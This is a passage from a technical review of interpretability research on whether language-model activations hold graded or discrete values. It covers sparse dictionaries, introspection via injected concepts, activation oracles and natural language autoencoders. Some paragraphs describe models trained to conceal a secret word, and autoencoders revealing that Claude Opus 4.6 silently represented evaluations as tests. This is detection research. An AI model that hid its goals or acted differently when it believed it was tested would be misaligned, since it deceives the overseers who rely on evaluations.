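The last result bears on the familiar complaint that latents "split" as dictionaries grow. A small dictionary had a latent for texts starting with "a". Medium-sized dictionaries had latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" instead, and the largest had both the general latent and the specific ones. When the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the "a" latent no longer disappeared. As with the circle, the apparently separate categories depended on how many latents could be active at once.

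Peng and colleagues also respond to the evidence for curves, arguing that atoms with correlated strengths can produce them. Suppose three atoms point in perpendicular directions, with strengths 1 + cos θ, 1 + cos(θ − 120°) and 1 + cos(θ + 120°). As θ increases from 0° to 360°, the activation traces a circle. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, this would still be one circular feature, because the three strengths don't vary independently. So atoms and circles can both correctly describe the same activations, and the useful unit depends on whether later layers read the three strengths separately or together.

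The uniqueness theorem relies on atoms having graded strengths, so "atomic" doesn't mean discrete. If atoms could only be on or off, each set of K atoms would produce only one activation, and the theorem requires more variety than that. The tests also did not use activations from inside a language model as it writes. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as the natural next place to look.

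### Are strengths on or off?

A more direct approach is to look at how strongly one latent activates across many inputs. If the latent stands for something discrete, its strengths might fall into two clusters, one at zero and one at some fixed value. *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding in Deep Neural Network* (2023) describes such a test for image classifiers. The test fits two bell curves to the values in each dimension of the second-to-last layer and compares the distance between the peaks with their widths. The values did form two tight clusters in networks designed to produce them.

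The circle shows how such a test can mislead. With eight directions and TopK set to one, a latent's strength is either 0 or between 0.92 and 1, which gives two clean clusters even though the angle is continuous. If a ReLU latent is active on the same 45° arc, its strengths fall smoothly to zero at the edges, and the clusters disappear. Plots can also create false gaps. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) warns that showing only the most strongly active samples leaves an empty space where the weak ones would be. Its own method doesn't force any strengths to zero, yet for a latent that responds to words like "their" and "her", 99% of 128,000 strengths were below 0.00002. This is evidence that the feature is usually absent, but it leaves open whether the feature comes in degrees when it is present.

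Rounding strengths to on or off and measuring the added error has a similar weakness, because the result for the same continuous circle depends on the dictionary. With eight directions and one active latent, rounding every strength to 0 or 1 raises the largest squared error on the circle only slightly, from 0.146 to 0.152. With four directions and two active latents, it raises that error from 0 to 0.27.

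Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, built the rounding into training so that the dictionary could adapt to it. They did this because many latents make sense only when they are strong. One latent in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, was active inside the documentation of Python programs at strengths in the top 70% of its range, and in all sorts of other text at lower strengths. They forced every strength to be 0 or 1, mostly in transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input. Replacing the MLP's output with the dictionary's prediction then hurt the model's predictions more than it did with unrestricted strengths.

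In the binary version, the average latent was easier to explain, but some new latents were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. No latent in the ordinary version was active on more than 10% of tokens. When the researchers weighted latents by how often they were active, the binary version was often less interpretable than the ordinary one. They suspect that information from weak activations had moved into these frequently active latents. If so, the weak activations held information the model needed, which is evidence against a purely on-or-off code.

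But the evidence is mixed. In a single run on a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters, the binary version scored higher even with the weighting (0.80 against 0.66). On the small model, after further training, it was also better at isolating known concepts in a few latents at three of the four layers tested. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant extra reconstruction error from a different binary design. These results don't show that the underlying code is discrete, because enough on-or-off latents can represent a graded quantity, just as eight binary digits can distinguish 256 values. Quirke and colleagues suggest dictionaries that mix binary and continuous latents, since some concepts seem better suited to binary latents and others to continuous ones.

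The measured damage also depends on the task. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) studies networks that expand an input into a much larger layer and keep only the strongest units. Training those units to be on or off did not hurt performance in classification, where the answer is a category, but it lowered R² by 0.010 to 0.037 in regression, where the answer is a number. These are not language models, but the result probably carries over to them, so a rounding test that uses only classification tasks can miss graded information.

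An older approach makes the network itself discrete. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman replaced the activations at each hidden layer with a combination of the few best-matching vectors from a learned list, then fine-tuned the network to work with the result. According to Quirke and colleagues' summary, the match depends on the angle between vectors, not their length, and the codes were easy to interpret and useful for steering. The modified network has a discrete medium, so the experiment shows that a language model can run on one. Because fine-tuning changed the weights, it doesn't show that the original network had a discrete code. Even the new code could represent a graded quantity in small steps, since a layer that uses eight of 1,000 vectors at once has about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible states.

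## Asking models to describe activations

A probe can only return the property that researchers trained it to find, but a description in words could mention anything in an activation, including things nobody thought to look for. Researchers get such descriptions either by asking a model about its own state or by training a second model, a decoder, to describe the first model's activations. A self-report shows what the model itself can put into words, while a decoder may describe content that the original model could never report.

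### A model's report on itself

A model can give a fluent but wrong explanation of its own work. In one case from 2025, a model's account of how it had added two numbers did not match the mechanism that researchers had traced inside it. Such errors are to be expected, because a model can repeat the schoolbook explanation of carrying the one, which is common in its training text, whatever its layers have done. That text contains almost nothing about combining angles on circles of different periods, which is how Llama-3.1-8B adds.

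*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in 2025) sets four conditions for a model's report about its own state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. The state must affect the report through the network's internal processing, which excludes a model that infers its state by reading what it has already written. The report must also come from a representation of the state itself, rather than just a tendency to say a particular word. Lindsey did not test this last condition directly.

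Lindsey put known content into a model's activations and then asked the model about it. For each of 50 random words, he prompted the model with "Tell me about" that word, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector. He then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, added one of these vectors to the residual stream, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said it detected a thought before writing the word, and named the concept.

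Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production Claude models gave a false alarm, so the true rate is probably below 3%. The vectors also did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions. Models trained only on text prediction did much worse. They gave frequent false alarms and had no net success.

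In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The vector had clearly affected its output, so a denial is weak evidence that the content is absent from the activations.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's default answer was that no one had injected a concept into its earlier context. But when the researchers converted its intermediate activations directly into token scores, they saw clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last few layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

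Researchers disagree about what such a model detects. It might notice only that something is odd. To test this, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) proposes making matching changes to the prompt. A model that only reacts to oddness would flag these as well as changes to its activations, while one that introspects would flag only the changes to its activations. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on two large open models and argues that detection doesn't depend on which concept is injected. Lindsey's results partly fit this, because Opus 4.1 also reported injected thoughts for 9 of 100 random vectors, though these had to be stronger than the concept vectors.

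But some of the content does reach a model's answers. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts into a model, its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which one it was. Random guessing would carry 0 bits, and perfect identification would carry 3.17.

Smaller models may not introspect on this test. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, injections caused a general shift in the scores of the answer words, which explained the model's apparent detections. For other models, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports a real causal link between the injection and the model's report. It kept the visible text fixed while moving the injection between positions, and identified internal components that influence whether the model reports an injection and which position it names.

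### Training a second model to read activations

Early decoders were not trained to describe activations. Researchers placed an activation from one model into the prompt of another, often a copy of the first, and let the second model continue the text. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains the decoder. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the target model first processes a prompt that gives it a known attribute, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. A separate language model writes questions and answers about that attribute. The decoder then receives the target's activations and a question, and learns to produce the answer.

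Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a much broader mixture. An oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the software takes the vector h at each placeholder and adds a rescaled copy of the activation v:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

The added part always has the same length as h, so activations of any size can be added without further adjustment. The roughly one million training examples included LatentQA's questions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the oracle receives the activations for up to 20 tokens and predicts the tokens before or after them. This last task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

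Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the figures were 59% and 52%. However, oracles often guess when they lack the information to answer, and some of their answers are too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which this was true of about half of the free-text answers.

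An oracle needs someone to ask the right question. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do not, because they learn by turning activations into text and back. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the target model. The first copy, the verbalizer, reads an activation and writes a description of a few hundred words at most. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimizes the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

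loss = |h − AR(z)|²

Here h is the activation, z is the description and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that reduce the loss.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English, and in some early runs they turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the two models on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in activations, up from 30–40% after this first stage. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the figure only slightly, which is good evidence that the information is in their ordinary meaning rather than a private code.

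The descriptions can also be used to predict what some edits will do. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When the added vector was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time.

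Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a task as a test without mentioning it in its output. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. It also flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and all of the flagged ones were conversations about designing evaluations.

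Individual statements in the descriptions are much less reliable. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text did not mention. Its claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at neighboring tokens rather than appearing only once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that reconstructions can improve without the claims becoming more accurate because the score compares vectors and does not check the claims.

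A decoder can also miss information that is present. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trained a small model to keep words from its context decodable, then tested a verbalizer on it. Between 44% and 63% of the verbalizer's statements about those words were correct, compared with about 80% for a probe that recovered the same share of the words.

### Does the answer come from the activation?

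A decoder is itself a language model, so its descriptions can include facts from its own training. If an activation encodes that the text mentions the United States, the decoder can output "dollar" whether or not the target model represented it.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, used six sets of factual questions from earlier work on decoders to test whether decoders reveal anything beyond the input text. A Llama 3 decoder trained with LatentQA answered 64% correctly from activations, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama 3 that saw only the text. The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the decoder's on most of the question sets. The tests therefore could not show whether the decoder had read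 anything beyond the input.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people with invented attributes and controlled which model learned about them. The decoder's accuracy varied between attributes, such as country and favorite food:

| Target trained on the invented facts | Decoder trained on them | Decoder's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 15–33% |
| No | Yes | 12–45% |

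The last row is the most damaging, because the decoder supplied facts the target had never learned. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, since the decoder had learned at most ten possible values for each attribute. The zero in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correct answer required invented terms the decoder had never seen. In the second row, a simple probe did about as well as the decoder, at 18–38%, so the facts may have been hard to read from these activations by any method.

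Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of the test, which used invented people but real foods, sports and countries. The attributes were unrelated to the names, so a decoder could not infer them from a name's apparent origin. With only the name in the prompt, their oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training. Their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. This shows that some information from the target's weights reached the oracle through the target's activations. The hidden-word results also support this, since the words never appeared in the prompts.

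*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that an oracle can still match a perfect reader on many tests just by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) compared text and descriptions more directly. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text. It seems to have represented these attributes without being able to report them reliably when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was even more accurate from the text alone, so the attributes could be inferred from the text. A verbalizer that had learned to make such inferences well could produce the same result.

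An activation is computed from the text, so a sufficiently capable model could in principle work out from the text whatever the activation contains. One way to test whether a decoder reads the activation is to change the activation while leaving the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing added directions for 58 concepts and checked whether the descriptions mentioned them. A decoder that relied only on the original text would miss the change, so success would show that the decoder reads the activation. It would not show that the decoder can distinguish the model's conclusions from its input, because the added directions come from activations that the model produces while processing text.

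### What words do to a graded code

Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve. A decoder that describes these activations in words might use "about forty characters" for every count from 36 to 44, then switch to "nearly fifty". Its descriptions would make a graded code look like a set of separate categories.

The verbalizer of an autoencoder could write a count as a numeral, such as "42", but its training does little to reward this. If the count explains 1% of the variance in the activations, leaving it out lowers the explained variance by at most one percentage point, in a description that already misses 20–40% of the variance. Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training made some descriptions less useful, for example about a book's period, even as reconstruction improved. They suggest that details that contribute little to reconstruction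 may be replaced by others that contribute more.

Decoders also lose the overall length of an activation. The oracle's formula divides by it, and natural language autoencoders scale every activation to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the reward in this form, so the reward depends only on direction. If a network stored a number purely as the length of the whole vector, the decoder would receive the same input for 40 and 60.

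A number stored along one direction among others could still be recovered after the activation is scaled. Suppose the rest of the activation has length 1, and the number's direction has strength 0.4 when the number is 40 and 0.6 when it is 60. The angle between the whole vector and the rest is then about 22° for 40 and 31° for 60, and scaling doesn't change these angles.

The opposite mistake is to infer a graded code from a smooth average of yes-or-no readings. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 away from representing its situation as a test, the share of flagged transcripts fell steadily as they steered harder. A graded internal variable would explain this, but so would a two-state variable that was in the "test" state for fewer and fewer transcripts. Flagging a transcript if any one of 50 tokens mentions a test distorts the scale further. If each token had an independent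 1% chance of mentioning a test, 39% of transcripts would be flagged, and doubling the chance to 2% would raise that to 64%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore say that the measure is useful for comparisons but not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

A better check is to compare a decoder's numerical answers with the known values of a graded variable. Researchers could take activations at every character count from 1 to 150, ask an oracle how many characters the line contains, and sample many answers for each. They should also test a text-only model and a probe on the same question. If the oracle's answers rise in steps but the probe can distinguish counts within a step, the steps come from the oracle and not the activation. Researchers could then keep the text the same, replace the six dimensions that carry the count with their average for another count,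 and check whether the oracle's answer changes to match.

As with a probe, wrong answers close to the true count would suggest an analog code, but correct answers alone wouldn't show one. Bazzani and Mossing's tests can't provide this evidence because they sorted bloggers' ages and books' periods into only three groups each.

*Detecting the Disturbance* injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, such as 7 and 3, and asked Llama 3.1 8B which injection was stronger. The model was more accurate when the strengths differed more, but only for injections in early layers. A graded difference can therefore influence a discrete verbal answer, even in a model whose apparent yes-or-no detection of injections was an artifact. The experiment imposed these strengths, however, so the result doesn't show that the model uses graded strengths for its own concepts.

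*Don't Ask* (2026) compared a model's numerical ratings of its own states with probe readings of those states. Steering the activations along emotional directions moved the ratings as expected, but a rating was often more strongly associated with the probe for a different concept than with the probe for the concept being rated. A decoder's numbers could also track the wrong variable, so a test of them should include a second graded variable that the question doesn't ask about.

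## What happens between two stored values

Averaging the activations for 40 and 60 tests only one point between them. Researchers can also move an activation from one state to another in small steps and record the model's response at each step. A gradual change in the response suggests a graded code, while an abrupt change suggests a discrete one. Researchers have mostly found abrupt changes in language models, but a graded code can also produce them.

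### Half one country, half another

The most detailed test comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the work behind the spider and Spanish examples. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

The input is country B (say, Spain) when α is 0 and country A (France) when α is 1. The researchers used sixteen pairs of countries with single-token names, and forty sentences. For each pair and sentence, they swept α from 0 to 1 and recorded the residual stream at the blended token in every layer.

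They then measured how far each activation lay along the straight line from the activation for pure B to the one for pure A, in the same sentence and layer:

share = (h(α) − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

The share is always 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, so only the values in between are informative. In the early layers, the share rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to α. From around layer 38, about a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at a threshold α. The switch remained about as sharp in all later layers.

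The researchers already had several signs that something changes around layer 38, but all of them came from the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which gives mostly unreadable output in earlier layers. The apparent change could therefore come from a weakness of the lens rather than a change in the model. The share is computed from activations alone, without the lens, so it is independent evidence of a change in the model.

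The lens readings are consistent with this. A few layers into the model, the lens ranked a country's name highly for pure inputs but not for even blends. By layer 38, it ranked one of the two names highly even for the most ambiguous blends.

The researchers measured the sharpness of the switch as a width, the amount α had to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. A perfectly proportional response would have a width of 0.8. The width fell steeply between layers 21 and 42, so the switch sharpened over about twenty layers rather than all at once at layer 38. The width was somewhat smaller in the J-space, the part of an activation that can be built from a few J-lens vectors, than in the rest of the activation.

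An average share of 0.5 could mean that every activation has a share of 0.5, or that half have a share of 0 and half a share of 1. To tell these apart, the researchers chose the most ambiguous α for each pair of countries and looked at each prompt separately. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. By about halfway through the model, most J-space shares had moved close to 0 or 1, while many shares for the rest of the activation were still near 0.5. Some layers later, the shares for both parts had split into two peaks.

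The two peaks show that the same kind of even blend ends up near one country in some prompts and near the other in others. They are not entirely separate evidence, though, because any sharp switch will produce them if its threshold varies between prompts. For example, if the threshold has a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 20% of prompts will have a share between 0.1 and 0.9 at the average threshold when the switch takes up 0.05 of the sweep, compared with about 95% when it takes up 0.4.

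### Plateaus between unrelated prompts

Researchers had already seen similar switches with ordinary prompts. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, changed early activations in GPT-2 small and measured the effect on its output. Small changes to an activation the model had produced itself made little difference, a pattern called an activation plateau. Theory had suggested this, because a network that computes with features in superposition has to stop interference from building up.

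Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in" instead of "very". They gradually moved the last token's activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's, and measured how far the final activation moved. The curve was flat at first, rose sharply, then flattened again. The flat parts correspond to what they call stable regions.

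Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The rise was steeper in larger models and after more training. Models with random weights gave an almost straight line, so networks learn these regions during training. The regions are much larger than the pieces into which a network's individual gates divide the space. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gate values in the last layer changed sign along a path that seemed to cross only one boundary.

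Prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave a nearly straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that both activations probably lie in the same stable region. But their curves show distance as a share of the total change, so a steady rise looks the same whether the output changes a little or a lot. A graded response to a quantity would also give a nearly straight line.

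Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) point out in *Activation plateaus* that such sudden changes raise questions about continuous features and steering. A plateau alone doesn't answer these questions, because a network could resist small disturbances equally in every direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* whether networks treat the directions of likely features differently from other directions.

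They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same, until the effect near the end of the model crossed a threshold. They then repeated this with mixtures of two directions, such as wealth and gender, and fitted the results with:

(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1

Here x and y are the amounts of the two directions that reach the threshold together, and x₀ and y₀ are the amounts that reach it alone. If p is 2, a mixture reaches the threshold as easily as a single direction, once each direction is scaled by its sensitivity. If p is higher, mixtures have less effect than single directions.

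The median p was 2.30 for directions found by contrasting pairs of prompts, and 2.02 for random directions. The average p for the contrasting directions was above 2 in all six models tested, including Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to the plateau pattern. The effect is small. With p at 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% larger than either one alone to have the same effect. This may be an underestimate, because in a toy network with known features, p fell from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6 when the tested directions were moderately misaligned with the true ones.

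This is some evidence that networks correct errors around particular features, but error correction doesn't require symbols. A network could remove other features' interference with one feature and still keep that feature's strength graded. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also suggest that plateaus could come from a mechanism that returns disturbed activations to a curved surface where real activations lie. This mechanism would protect graded values just as well as symbols.

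### Curves and straight lines

If real activations lie on a curve, the straight line between two of them passes through points that the model rarely or never produces on its own. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared the curve with the straight line in Llama 3.1 8B. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked the model questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 successive points along either the curve or the straight line.

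Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Along straight lines, probability jumped between values that were not neighbors. Near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any of the possible answers. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the answers strayed from the model's normal output distributions, added up along each route:

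| Variable | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Age is a quantity, but the model still jumped between ages when its activations were moved along a straight line between two stored ages. Such a jump is therefore not enough to show that a code is discrete.

Simple geometry can produce much of this effect. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle, and a later operation chooses the day with the nearest angle. The operation chooses Tuesday or Wednesday for two-thirds of the way from Monday to Thursday around the circle, but for only 29% of the way along the straight line between them. Monday and Thursday split the rest of the line equally. At the line's midpoint, the vector is less than a quarter of its normal length, so other content in the activation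 can easily overwhelm it. So even an ideal dial can produce a response that is flat, then steep, then flat again.

Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a natural sequence of output distributions and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24, so the curve captures less of what matters for the output.

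Other studies also favor curves. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's predictions between distributions with means from 300 to 700. Following a fitted curve kept the predictions much closer to the intended distributions than following a straight line did. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that its curved method worked best where the activations were strongly curved.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small video model on a driving game, and the model stored a car's position on a hill. When the activations were moved along the curve between two positions, the car moved smoothly in the decoded images, but along the straight line it became blurred or ambiguously placed before appearing at its destination.

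A smooth transition along the curve doesn't prove that the code is analog either. The researchers drew the curve through the averages in order, so it would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday even if each day had an unrelated direction. The stretch between neighboring values is more informative, but with weekdays the model has few in-between answers to give. When Gupta and colleagues moved a weekday activation halfway to the next day along the circle, the model's predicted departure time barely changed.

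Ages would allow a stricter test. An experimenter could leave the average for 50 out of the fit, then check whether the point on the curve between 49 and 51 makes the model answer "50". If each age had an unrelated direction, that point should not produce this answer. Repeating the test in earlier layers would also help. Only four of Llama's 32 layers come after layer 28, so activations at layer 28 should closely reflect the probabilities of the possible answers.

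### Peaked readouts and the symbol hypothesis

The idea for blending countries came from neuroscience. In global workspace theory, the brain makes information reportable by broadcasting it to many specialized processes. Entry into the workspace is all-or-none, a property called ignition, so a stimulus near the threshold of perception either sets off a sudden, widespread response or quickly fades.

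In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory, describe another possible parallel between the model and the brain. From about a third of the way through the model, J-lens readouts are sharply peaked, with a few tokens scoring far above the rest of the vocabulary. Dehaene and Naccache think that high-level human thought uses symbols, which the brain imitates with continuous activity. They would expect such a system to have peaked activity, and they suggest exploring the parallel further.

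However, a peaked readout shows only that few tokens are strongly active at once, and their strengths could still be graded. The usual measure of peakedness is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and rises when a few values are extreme. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tokens are active and the rest have a score of zero. If all ten have a score of 1, the excess kurtosis is about 1,000. If their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is about 1,800, so the graded code is more peaked than the on-or-off one. A model that represented a count as a smooth bump over "41", "42" and "43" would also have a peaked readout, because three tokens are a tiny part of the vocabulary.

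In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache said that ignition remained to be demonstrated and proposed testing for it directly by showing a multimodal model an image at gradually increasing contrast. If ignition occurs, the image's content should switch on in the J-space at some threshold, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. At the threshold, the distribution of J-space activity across runs should have two peaks. In a later note, they described the blended-country result as a quick transition from early ambiguity to an all-or-none representation.

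The parallel with the brain is limited because the same stimulus can have different outcomes in the brain on different trials, while a language model's activations are normally the same each time it processes the same input. The two peaks in the country experiment therefore come from differences between prompts. The contrast test would similarly need different images or added noise to produce a spread of outcomes.

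The contrast test also varies only the strength of the evidence and keeps the value of the content fixed. If "dog" appears in the J-space only above 20% contrast, the model has a threshold for detecting dogs, but it could still represent the dog's size on a scale. Dehaene and Naccache allow for this, since they expect content to be either present in the workspace or absent, but its intensity to vary. They cite continuous variation in the intensity of Claude's emotion representations.

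### The same sweep with a quantity

A switch between Spain and France is a natural result, whatever code the model uses for quantities. No country lies between them in the way that 50 lies between 40 and 60, so a sentence about visiting one calls for a choice. Countries may also be unusually favorable cases. When the researchers exchanged the J-lens components of two items, the model gave the expected new answer in 42 of 48 trials with facts about countries, but in none of 48 with number relations. (Doubling the strength of the swap often did produce the expected answer.)

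Blended embeddings also don't occur in ordinary text, where each token has its own fixed embedding. Early layers might correct a blend toward one of the two tokens, as if it were a noisy copy. The network may also respond differently to artificial activations than to real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that activations built from sparse autoencoder latents lacked the plateaus around real activations. Researchers could avoid both problems by using ordinary sentences with clues that favor France or Spain to different degrees.

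The jump could also come from the processing between layers, even if the activation could store intermediate values. Shinkle notes that attention can produce a plateau-like effect because it turns scores into weights exponentially. Suppose a head chooses between two sources, and the difference between their scores rises steadily from −10 to 10 during the sweep. The weight on one source then goes from 10% to 90% within 22% of the sweep. The head's output would stay near one of two values for most of the sweep, even if the next layer stored it on a graded scale.

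For the countries, processing before layer 38 must produce much of the jump, since the activations are already near one end or the other by then. To test whether later layers can use intermediate values, researchers could insert a halfway activation into a layer after 38. If the later layers always push it towards one country, the activation functions as a two-state code for those layers. Janiak and colleagues made a limited comparison of this kind in Qwen2-1.5B. When they started the interpolation after layer 7 instead of layer 1, the output changed more smoothly but still jumped clearly near the middle.

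The missing control is to repeat the country sweep with a graded variable. One version would blend the embeddings of 40 and 60 in sentences such as "The bus was carrying ___ passengers". The share along the line would not be enough to interpret the result, because it would be about 0.5 both for a true 50 and for an unresolved mixture of 40 and 60. The researchers would also need to compare the blended activation with real activations for the numbers in between, and ask the model to use the number, for example by adding 10:

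| Activation at the midpoint | Share | Answer after adding 10 | Likely code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the real activation for 50 | About 0.5 | 60 | Graded |
| Half of 40 and half of 60 | About 0.5 | Unclear, or split between 50 and 70 | No usable value in between |
| Close to 40 or 60 | Near 0 or 1 | 50 or 70 | A choice between two states |

A gradual shift through 50 would be good evidence for a graded code. A jump would be harder to interpret, because the model might identify the token before placing the number on a scale. The number of characters in a line would be a better variable, since it is spread over many tokens and every count occurs in ordinary text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers could move an early activation from the average for 30 characters to the average for 60, once along the fitted curve and once along a straight line. They could then track the nearest count in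 each later layer and the model's predictions of line breaks. If the code is graded, the point for 45 on the curve should remain near 45, even when that count was left out of the fit. If the model stores separate states, activations for left-out counts should drift towards the counts it represents, and its predictions should change in steps.
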